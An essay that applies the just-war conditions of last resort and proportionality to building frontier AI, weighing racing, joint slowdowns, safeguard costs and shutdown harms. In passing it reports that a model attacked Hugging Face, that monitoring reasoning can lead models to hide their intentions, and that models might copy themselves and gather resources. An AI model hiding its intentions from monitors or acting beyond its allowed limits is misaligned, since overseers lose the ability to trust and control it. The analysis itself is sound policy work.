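Anthropic has been open about why it builds a technology that it considers dangerous. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it calls its work a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave the field to developers who care less about safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers. As a claim of last resort, the argument has three premises:

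1. Others will build dangerous AI systems anyway.
2. The outcome will be better if we take part.
3. No safer course would do as much good.

The words "as much good" make the argument too easy for the developer, who could reject a safer course that does nine tenths of the good at a tenth of the risk. Under Lazar's account, the developer would have to show that the last tenth of the good was worth the much greater risk.

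Building AI also differs from self-defence in who is put at risk, which should make the test stricter. A defender harms her attacker, while a developer endangers billions of people who threaten nobody, most of whom have had no say in the matter.

Whether a developer meets the last-resort condition depends largely on which alternatives it considers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War*, if the only alternative to war is submission, last resort becomes the same question as proportionality. The choice between building AI and leaving it to authoritarian powers likewise has only two options, and anyone who accepts that framing will stop looking for a third. Amodei doesn't fully accept it himself, since he also calls building too fast reckless and says that Anthropic has sought a middle way.

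### "Others will build it anyway"

The evidence for this premise is good if "others" means at least one other company. The leading American developers are often only months apart, and Amodei puts their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. If one company stopped alone, development of the technology would probably continue.

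A company might still affect when the technology arrives. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. By his own reasoning, a company does harm if it brings those models forward by a year, even if somebody else would have built them later. thezvi argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, leads other companies to race as well. If he is right, somebody else would build the technology within the next decade anyway, but may not do so within the next two years, which is the period Amodei is worried about.

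The premise can also be circular. Suppose five companies would each stop if the other four did. Each can truthfully say that the others will go on building, but only because the others expect the same of it. The premise would no longer hold if all five stopped together.

### "The outcome will be better if we take part"

Amodei's main evidence for this is that good practices spread. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators, which came soon after Anthropic's, fits this pattern. The Future of Life Institute's grades also give the premise some support, because if Anthropic, with a C+, left the frontier to companies with lower grades, the average level of care there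 would fall.

But a company that takes part also adds to the competition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% without the company. Its good example reduces the risk by a quarter, to 15%, but its competition makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk by a third, back to 20%. The company has then made nobody safer, even though its good example had a real effect. No one has measured either effect, so a developer that describes only its good example has not established the premise.

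thezvi accepts that good practices spread but thinks that even Anthropic's are woefully inadequate, so he considers running both races a poor bargain. He adds that Amodei himself admits that a company can lead on safety from second place. That weakens the case for being first, though a company that aims for second place in such a close race may end up fourth.

Developers also have a strong interest in believing this premise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion. The premise may still be true, but when a company profits from believing it, outsiders need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's opinion of itself.

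In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders suggests that developers guard against self-deception by looking for rules that would be good for everyone in a similar position to adopt, rather than judging each decision by what seems best at the time. "Build if you think you are more careful than your competitors" does badly by this standard, because most developers probably think they are, so nearly all of them would build. "Slow down if your competitors agree to do the same" does much better, because the result gets safer as more companies adopt it.

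### "No safer course would do as much good"

A company that wants to make AI safer has several options besides building the most powerful model it can.

A developer could study the models it already has instead of building a more dangerous one. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, safety researchers have years of work to do on these models. He could reply that new models fail in new ways. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. Compared with studying today's models, he says, studying those would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models may also turn out to be poor guides to their successors. That is a good reason to build the next model at some point, but a weak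 reason to build it before researchers have learned what they can from the current one.

A company could also keep building but wait longer between steps. Anthropic's waiting period for new models is only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links this gap to pressure from investors, who want the company to keep pace with its competitors.

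Amodei wants a law to require a wait of two or three months, so he evidently thinks waiting would be safer. But if the leading companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic could lose its whole lead by waiting that long alone, whereas no company would lose its place if all of them had to wait. Anthropic has therefore described a safer course that it can't easily take unless the others do too.

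This table uses invented numbers to show how large the difference can be for two developers:

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 10% |
| Only one slows down | 9% |
| Both slow down | 3% |

A company that considers only its own decision sees that slowing down would lose its lead and remove one percentage point of risk. If both companies slowed down, they could remove seven points. So whether building dangerous AI is a last resort depends largely on whether developers can slow down together.

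### The proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The passage does not call for an immediate slowdown.

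Amodei's first essay followed in September. He wants companies to keep training models but leave enough time to make them safe. He proposes three steps: evaluators inside every company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

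His second essay, on 30 November, turned much of this into principles for American law. Of these, the waiting period would slow development the most. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the responsible agency could extend it. Authorities could also block the training or use of a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safety and security.

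OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The proposal would set limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI still calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But the company says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future.

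| Proposal | What would slow down | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet; it supports having the option | Industry, government and society |
| Amodei's first essay, September | The rate at which models become more capable | Companies in democratic countries, then other governments |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | The use of new models to build their successors, and models without adequate protection | The US Congress |
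| OpenAI's statement, 30 November | Progress past each capability threshold | All leading developers |

OpenAI's statement supports the view that competition is the main obstacle. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and that its halt in September had a "real competitive cost". People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that, with common standards, companies would not fall behind for putting safety first.

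For the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Companies could report this number without revealing how they built the model, but they would have to test their models on the same text. Further training can also make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so the thresholds would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

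Google DeepMind's position is harder to establish. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expressed support for Amodei's first essay. Google then released its four Gemini models. The releases don't prove bad faith, because the company may have finished most of the work on the models before September, and Amodei's essay did not call for a halt to releases. But a general endorsement did not require Google to give anything up, so it is much weaker evidence than a delay or a promise that outsiders can check.

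### Whether a joint slowdown is a real option

Within two days of Amodei's first essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all endorsed it. Their endorsements seriously weaken the claim that others will build dangerous AI anyway, because American developers usually mean these companies when they say "others". Four obstacles remain.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so he wants an exemption for agreements on the rate of progress.

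Someone must be able to check compliance with a limit on self-improving AI, which The New Indian Express compares with arms control. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests left out underground ones because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, but only if they see enough, and OpenAI's first agreements limit their access. Someone must also be able to punish violations. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as a model for his evaluators, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

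Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Some critics also distrust the officials who would enforce such a plan. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the regulators, and that the leading companies would write rules that keep newcomers out. A slowdown could do serious harm if it gave a few companies lasting power, so its supporters have to account for that harm when they argue that it is the safer option.

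Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He estimates that lead at six to 12 months, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is about 12% to 23% of it. If the leading American companies had all delayed together, they could have waited considerably longer and still been ahead. The lead could be smaller than he thinks, and Chinese developers could shorten it by stealing or imitating American models. But for the first few months, a handful of American companies could agree to slow down together with their own government's permission and without a treaty with Beijing.

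A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation. The New Indian Express describes a model of a race between two powers, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on the gap between the powers, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. A large advantage from winning leaves less room for agreement. The model also covers a race in which the leader pauses while the other side hurries to catch up. Amodei would address this danger by restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the model, however, the side that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might therefore do more for a joint slowdown than another export ban.

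### The case for each side

The developers can say that no company can bring about a joint slowdown by itself, just as no government can make peace by itself. Anthropic has proposed such a slowdown, promised to admit evaluators, and called for laws that would bind it. It has delayed its next model and, according to Global News, has paused the general release of new frontier models and repaired more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. If competitors and governments still refuse to cooperate, Anthropic can either build more carefully than its competitors or leave the work to less careful companies. Under the comparative reading, building can be the better option even though nobody has tried all the alternatives.

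Critics can answer that the companies have described the safer course themselves but have not yet done everything they could to make it available. A government that calls war its last resort should be able to say what peace terms it would accept. Similarly, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that also bound China would remove the first reason. If he would still oppose it, his case for building rests on the claim that the benefits justify the risk, rather than on what others will do, and that is a question of proportionality.

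The developers have the better argument about staying in the industry, because a careful company that leaves gives up its influence and probably doesn't stop anyone else. But the critics are more persuasive about speed, because good reasons to take part don't justify every new frontier model, just as an army with a just cause must still avoid unnecessary harm in each attack. For each new model, a developer should be able to explain what the model lets it learn or prevent that the last one didn't, and why it can't wait another three months.

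A company that believes its own argument could also publicly offer to stop if named competitors stop, and state the terms for starting, checking and ending the halt. If the others refused, the company would lose very little, and there would be much better evidence than anyone has now that they would build dangerous AI anyway.

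## Weighing harms, benefits and costs: the proportionality condition

The proportionality condition requires that the harm or cost of a course of action not be excessive for the good that people can expect from it. Even if building dangerous AI were a developer's last resort, it could still be wrong, because the danger could be too great for the good the technology is likely to do.

An act can be a last resort and still be disproportionate. Suppose the only treatment that can save a patient's finger is an operation that kills one patient in five. The operation is a last resort, but a sensible surgeon would let the patient lose the finger. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), gives a political example. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for war. Even if nothing else could have freed the country, most people think that defending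 it by force would have been horribly wrong, because it would have risked a global nuclear war.

European Union law combines both conditions in a test with three steps, which courts apply when a public authority restricts people's freedom. The EU's Court of Justice used it in 1990, for example, when it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. Suppose a government ordered AI companies to check every user's passport, to keep terrorists from getting help with biological weapons. A court would ask whether the order was:

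1. *Suitable.* The checks must be able to serve their purpose. They would fail this step if terrorists could simply use other people's accounts.
2. *Necessary.* No milder measure may work as well. Companies could perhaps check only the users who ask for advanced help with biology. This step matches the last-resort condition.
3. *Not excessive.* Even if no milder measure works, the harm must not outweigh the good. The order would shut out everyone without a passport, which may be too high a price for a small reduction in risk.

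The example also shows that safety measures can be disproportionate. Anyone assessing them has to weigh the harm of restricting AI as well as the harm of building it.

### Which benefits and harms count

In judging whether a war is proportionate, Hurka counts nearly every kind of harm but only some benefits. The benefits that count are those that belong to the war's just causes, such as stopping an invasion, along with a few related aims, such as deterring the next one. A war might also end a recession, speed up scientific research or please soldiers who are bored with training, but none of these benefits can justify killing people. Damage to the economy, however, does count against a war.

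Economic benefits can count if they come from achieving the just cause. If an invader had seized oil fields and driven up the world price of oil, Hurka would count the lower price that came from freeing the fields. He would not count new jobs in weapons factories, because they come only from the means of fighting.

Under a similar rule, a company that builds dangerous AI to keep careless competitors from leading the industry could count the catastrophes it prevents as a benefit, but not its profits. *Proportionality and Just Cause*, a 2014 article, makes the related argument that an aggressor's gains cannot offset what his victims suffer. By the same reasoning, the money a fraudster makes with a model does not count as a benefit of the model.

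Medical cures and everyday convenience are harder cases. War involves deliberate killing, while an AI developer imposes a risk, and people accept small risks for ordinary benefits all the time. Hardly anyone would ban delivery vans, though they kill pedestrians every year and much of what they carry is trivial. Ignoring all the ordinary benefits of AI would therefore be too strict. Hurka's restriction becomes more convincing as the risk grows. He points out that even a million people may not kill someone to save themselves from being tickled, because a trivial benefit doesn't justify killing just because many people share it. By the same reasoning, saving a billion users ten minutes a day is a poor reason to run a serious risk of catastrophe, and a cure for cancer would be a much better one.

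A developer also needs a baseline for measuring benefits and harms. If a war kills 10,000 civilians but removes a dictator who would have killed 100,000, it saves 90,000 lives compared with leaving him in power. Hurka adds that the baseline must be a morally permissible alternative, since a country cannot justify one bad war by saying it would otherwise fight a worse one. A company likewise cannot defend releasing a model with weak safeguards by saying it would otherwise have released it with none.

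Whether a developer must count harm that criminals do with its model depends on how far other people's wrongdoing reduces our own responsibility. If it removed all of our responsibility, as a developer might argue, NATO could justifiably have defended Czechoslovakia even knowing that nuclear war would follow, because the Soviet Union would have been to blame. Hurka finds that very hard to accept. He also describes a middle view, on which we are less responsible only if the victims themselves make the wrongful choice, or if someone's choice changes the amount of harm without starting a new harmful process. He doesn't settle which view is right. Under the middle view, an AI-assisted attack would count fully against the developer, because the victims made no wrongful choice and the attack is a new harmful process.

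### Risks to people who have not agreed

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI developers to a reckless taxi driver. A passenger is riding with two close relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise ahead of them, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

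Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, sees three differences between the driver and the head of an AI company about to release a more powerful model. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three mean the company should be even more careful than the driver.

The size of the stakes could also favour the company, because AI might do far more good than saving five minutes. Suppose a passenger is having a heart attack, and reaching the hospital five minutes earlier would raise her chance of survival from 50% to 60%. The jump has a 1% chance of killing four people, so on average it would save 0.1 lives and lose 0.04. It would be defensible if the others in the car agreed. Judging the company by comparison with the taxi therefore requires estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much good AI will do.

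People disagree greatly about how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2%, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help against them. For eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström doesn't state his own Faust parameter, but he puts the current risk at 10% or more, far above what he would accept. Many people would dispute that estimate, but he replies that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that they have not done so.

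He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35). Even someone who accepts Aaronson's figure should therefore apply it to AI development as a whole.

Consent is harder to apply to a risky technology than to medicine, where a patient can refuse an operation. If everyone on Earth could refuse the technology, one person could stop almost any large project, but under any weaker rule some people would face a risk they had rejected. Häggström therefore looks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says no such election has taken place.

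Polls give some idea of how people might vote. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64% of Americans believe that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The question was about superintelligence, so the result is weak evidence of what people think about the models on sale today. Still, companies are offering to work on safety during development, when most respondents want proof of it beforehand.

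An American election would also leave out most of the people at risk. Human-rights law can cover them, because a state may be responsible when activities on its territory threaten lives abroad. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use this law to argue that states must regulate AI:

1. Human-rights treaties forbid the arbitrary taking of life. A killing is arbitrary if it has no basis in law, if it is disproportionate to its aim, or if a less harmful means was available.
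2. No aim, whether medical, scientific or military, could justify losing control of AI in a way that led to human extinction.
3. States must protect people from foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. The danger doesn't have to be immediate. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.
4. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse a state from acting against serious or irreversible harm.

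This argument places the duty on governments. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that private companies have no such duty under current international human-rights law, and that lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires.

The second step is also weak because it concerns an outcome, while governments and developers have to judge a risk. No benefit could justify ending humanity, but it doesn't follow that every action with some chance of doing so is disproportionate. Häggström himself would not object to a model whose chance of ending civilisation was one in 10^30. The legal argument gives states good reason to investigate and reduce the danger, but no way to determine how much risk may remain.

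### The cost of delay

People who want to move faster reply that delay also leads to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will eventually die and a successful superintelligence might cure most diseases and slow ageing. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only the interests of people who already exist.

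A calculation with invented numbers shows how he can reach such a conclusion. Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and superintelligence would extend this to 400 years if it went well and kill everyone at once if it didn't. Building it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 90%, because a 10% chance of 400 years averages out to 40 years.

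Hardly anyone would take that bet on behalf of the whole world, which is a good reason to distrust a rule based only on average lifespan. Bostrom also uses more complicated models. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a post about the paper, he says he would not argue that this standpoint is correct, though he thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

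Supporters of delaying AI can also go too far by discounting what people alive today may lose, since years of life and medical breakthroughs are not negligible to the people who would miss out on them. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes these supporters as accepting such losses but considering them negligible beside the survival of humanity.

The lives lost by delaying superintelligence can be compared directly with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to no more expected deaths than a 0.75-point increase in the chance of extinction. The delay would therefore be worthwhile, even counting only people alive today, if it reduced that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. If a joint slowdown could reduce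 it from 10% to 3%, the same calculation would justify a delay of about nine years.

Bostrom's argument is therefore a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weak one to a delay that researchers would use well. A patient who needs risky surgery may also choose to wait until the surgeon has more experience, and the surgeon needs the patient's consent to operate.

### When a developer owes one more safeguard

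In 1944, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been looking after it was away. When the case reached the appeal court in 1947, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He proposed a test that lawyers now call the Hand formula. The owner owes a precaution if

*burden of the precaution < probability of the accident × loss if it happens*

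Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so the right-hand side should contain only the reduction in probability that the safeguard brings.

Suppose an AI developer faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. A new safeguard would halve that chance and cost $50 million a year. If the developer values each life at $10 million, the disaster would be a loss of $10 billion, and the safeguard saves

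*1/2,000 × $10 billion = $5 million a year*

Under the Hand formula, the developer doesn't owe the safeguard, because it costs ten times as much as it saves.

British law sets a stricter test, under which an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Court of Appeal set out this test in 1949, after a miner, Mr Edwards, died under a collapsed section of underground road that his employer had not supported. The law sets no figure for gross disproportion, but at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones.

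With a factor of three, the developer would have to spend up to $15 million a year to save $5 million, so it could still refuse the safeguard. With a factor of ten, the limit would be exactly $50 million. The choice of factor can decide a case, so a regulator should set the factor before anyone does the calculation.

The result changes completely if the disaster would kill 100,000 people:

| Deaths in the disaster | Value of the safeguard per year | Cost per year | Owed under the Hand formula? | Owed with a factor of three? |
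|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 million | $50 million | No | No |
| 100,000 | $500 million | $50 million | Yes | Yes |

There are good reasons to prefer the British rule for AI. The Hand formula treats a dollar of cost to the company like a dollar of harm to a stranger, although the company earns money from the risk and the stranger doesn't. The company also usually makes the estimates, and it has an interest in keeping the estimates of harm low. The European Commission takes a similar view of precautionary rules, saying that their proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis" (quoted in Druzin and colleagues).

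But the developer's costs also matter. Hurka thinks an army must accept some extra casualties and expense to spare enemy civilians, but need not sacrifice hundreds of soldiers or spend billions of dollars to save a few civilians. By analogy, a developer should accept considerable expense and delay to protect the public, but not unlimited expense and delay for a tiny reduction in risk.

**How uncertainty changes the answer.** The calculation above treats the 1-in-1,000 chance as known, but experts' estimates of AI risks can easily differ by a factor of ten. For the disaster with 1,000 deaths, a different estimate can reverse the verdict:

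| Yearly chance of the disaster | Value of the safeguard per year | Owed under the Hand formula? | Owed with a factor of three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | No | No |
| 1 in 200 | $25 million | No | Yes |
| 1 in 50 | $100 million | Yes | Yes |

A developer that uses only the most likely estimate may wrongly refuse a safeguard. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000 and a 20% chance that it is 1 in 50. If it used only the first figure, it could refuse the safeguard. But the average value is 0.8 × $5 million + 0.2 × $100 million, or $24 million a year, and with a factor of three the developer must adopt the safeguard. The less likely estimate changes the result because it accounts for $20 million of the $24 million.

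Better evidence is also worth money. Under the Hand formula, $24 million is still too little to justify the safeguard. But a study that could establish which figure was right would have a 20% chance of showing that the safeguard was worth $50 million a year more than it cost, so the study would be worth up to $10 million for a single year's decision. A company that says the risk is too uncertain to justify a safeguard should therefore be able to show what it is spending to reduce the uncertainty.

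**Where the duty ends.** Each safeguard leaves less risk for the next one to remove. In the case with 100,000 deaths, suppose the developer could add a series of safeguards that each cost $50 million a year and halve the remaining risk. The first is worth $500 million a year, the second $250 million, and the sixth about $16 million. The Hand formula requires the first four. A factor of three, which requires safeguards that cost up to three times their benefit, adds the fifth. Reviewers should judge each safeguard separately, because a company could make a cheap, effective one look too expensive by bundling it with a costly one that does little.

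OpenAI's new monitoring is one of the few safeguards whose cost a developer has published. It adds a reported 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though OpenAI says the figure varies substantially between kinds of work. If the company monitors a tenth of all its computing, this adds 2% to the total, and if it monitors half, 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors and will not pass the cost on to customers. The total burden also includes time, because OpenAI says that its stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

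Outsiders therefore can't put a dollar figure on the burden and have no estimate of the harm that the monitoring prevents, but they do know what went wrong without it. Constantin reports that OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face. In effect, OpenAI put the probability in the Hand formula too low, which made a safeguard it needed look unnecessary.

### When a shutdown hurts the people who depend on a model

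An emergency shutdown can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose hospitals use a model to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, and its developer learns that someone may also be using it to prepare an attack that would kill 10,000 people. No milder step would reliably stop that person, so a shutdown meets the last-resort condition. But the hospitals would work more slowly without the model, and the developer expects this would cause two extra deaths a day.

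If the shutdown would last three days, it would cost six lives. Whether that is proportionate depends on how likely the attack is:

| Chance that a shutdown prevents the attack | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.06% | 6 | 6 | Borderline |
| 0.01% | 1 | 6 | No |

The answer can change during the emergency. If the staff first put the chance at 1% and learn after a day that the suspicious requests probably came from a university laboratory, they might lower their estimate to 0.01%. Keeping the model off for two more days would then lose four lives to save one, so they should turn it back on. Their first decision would still have been right on the evidence they had at the time.

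The developer might blame the hospitals for the extra deaths if they ignored its advice to keep a backup. Hurka discusses a similar question about the 1991 Gulf War, in which bombing damaged Iraq's water plants and some people died later because the Iraqi government was slow to repair the plants. Under his middle view, the bombers would be less responsible for those deaths, because the government's failure only increased harm that the bombing had started. The same view might reduce the developer's share of the blame. But the patients did not choose to go without a backup, so the staff should still count their lives in full when deciding whether to stop the model.

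It is better to prevent this dilemma by requiring hospitals to have a backup before selling them the model. Without one, the developer's emergency stop is harder to use. If a backup reduced the extra deaths from two a day to one every five days, a three-day shutdown would cause an average of 0.6 extra deaths. The staff could then justify the shutdown if it had at least a 0.006% chance of preventing the attack, a tenth of the previous figure.

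Research models are easier to stop than models that essential services depend on. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. That rule is proportionate for a training run, where a false alarm mostly wastes the company's computing time, but applying it to a model that helps to run emergency rooms could cause more deaths than it prevented.

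### If extinction is at stake

Some people argue that proportionality doesn't limit what society should spend to prevent human extinction, because the loss would be so large that any safeguard with the slightest chance of helping would be worth its cost.

The arithmetic seems to support them. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, so a safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $80 billion. The loss is much larger if future generations count. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

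Häggström doubts such calculations, though he thinks the danger from AI is unacceptable. Crossing a street also carries some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. If any chance of extinction outweighed every ordinary benefit, nobody could justify leaving the house. He gives the calculation very serious weight but will not condemn a one-in-a-million risk on that basis alone.

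Extinction can also be at stake on both sides. Aaronson hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers, so delay might carry some risk of extinction too. Safeguards can also backfire. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning doesn't stop all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intentions. When both choices carry some risk of extinction, the judge can't choose between them by the size of the loss and has to rely on ordinary evidence about which risk is greater.

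The money value of a life also stops making sense on this scale. Economists get figures such as $10 million per life from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Multiplying that by eight billion people gives several hundred times the world's annual output, which nobody could pay.

Druzin and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of comparing the cost-effectiveness of safeguards instead of weighing each against the value of humanity. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle. He accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, but wants regulators to choose the cheapest way of achieving it. Suppose a company has $100 million to spend. One safeguard would use the whole budget and reduce the risk by 20%. Two others cost $50 million each, and each removes 15%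 of whatever risk remains. Together they reduce it by about 28%, so the company should choose those two, and it can work this out without putting a price on extinction.

A company can use cost-effectiveness to decide which safeguards to buy first, but its acceptance criterion determines when it may stop. As in HSE's bands, the company may not leave out a safeguard because of its cost while the risk is above the limit, and the rule of gross disproportion applies only below it. The enormous stakes are then a reason to set a very low limit, and the company doesn't have to weigh them in every decision about a safeguard.

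They are also a strong reason to take precautions that require little sacrifice, such as further study. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The report that Häggström quotes found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". Waiting would have done harm too, because the war was still going on. If a month's delay had led to 100,000 deaths, it would have been worthwhile only if the extra work had more than about a 1-in-23,000 chance of revealing a real danger to the 2.3 billion people then alive.

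OpenAI used similar words in 2023. Its report on GPT-4 said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that further research was needed to understand these risks. OpenAI released the model anyway. The chance of disaster was probably very small, but the company was not trying to end a war, and a few more weeks of study would mainly have cost it money and delayed the release.

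## After a failure: which missing measure counts as a fault

After any failure, someone can name a precaution that nobody took and that might have prevented it. If GPT-4 had caused a disaster after its release, critics would have pointed to the further research that OpenAI had called for. They could have made the same complaint if OpenAI had spent another year on research, because there is always one more study to do. Walzer similarly objects to a literal "last" resort because a government can always send one more diplomatic note.

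A calculation with invented numbers shows how easy it is to find such a measure. Suppose a developer has left 50 possible measures unused, and each would have stopped a tenth of possible failures, independently of the others. Then, for any given failure,

*chance that at least one unused measure would have stopped it = 1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%*

On average, five of the 50 would have worked, so a critic who goes through the list afterwards will almost certainly find one.

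Adopting more measures makes failures rarer but hardly protects the developer from this criticism. If it had adopted 25 of the 50 measures, it would have prevented about 93% of the failures. When one of the remaining 7% occurs, there is also about a 93% chance that at least one of the other 25 would have stopped it.

Real measures overlap, which lowers these figures. If all 50 stopped the same tenth of failures, the chance would be only 10%. But after a failure, critics can also keep adding new measures that would have stopped that particular failure. Naming a measure that would have helped therefore proves little about whether the developer was at fault.

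### Why people call one omission the cause

Suppose Flora promises to water her neighbour's orchids but forgets, and they die. They would have lived if she had watered them, but also if the postman or anyone else on Earth had. Beebee (2004) discusses a case like this in *Causing and Nothingness*. If an omission is a cause whenever the event would not have happened without it, billions of people caused the orchids to die.

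Beebee, a philosopher, concludes that omissions are never causes. In her view, people single out Flora because she broke a norm, which is a fact about her duties, not about causation. *Causation by Omission* (McGrath, 2005) accepts that omissions can be causes but makes norms part of the definition. An omission causes an event if it would have been normal for the missing thing to prevent the event. Flora's promise made it normal for her to water the plants, and a smoke alarm's purpose makes it normal for the alarm to wake people in a fire.

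Both accounts need a norm to distinguish Flora from the postman. So a critic who says a developer failed to do something should also say what required it, such as a law, the company's own policy, or the care any reasonable developer would take.

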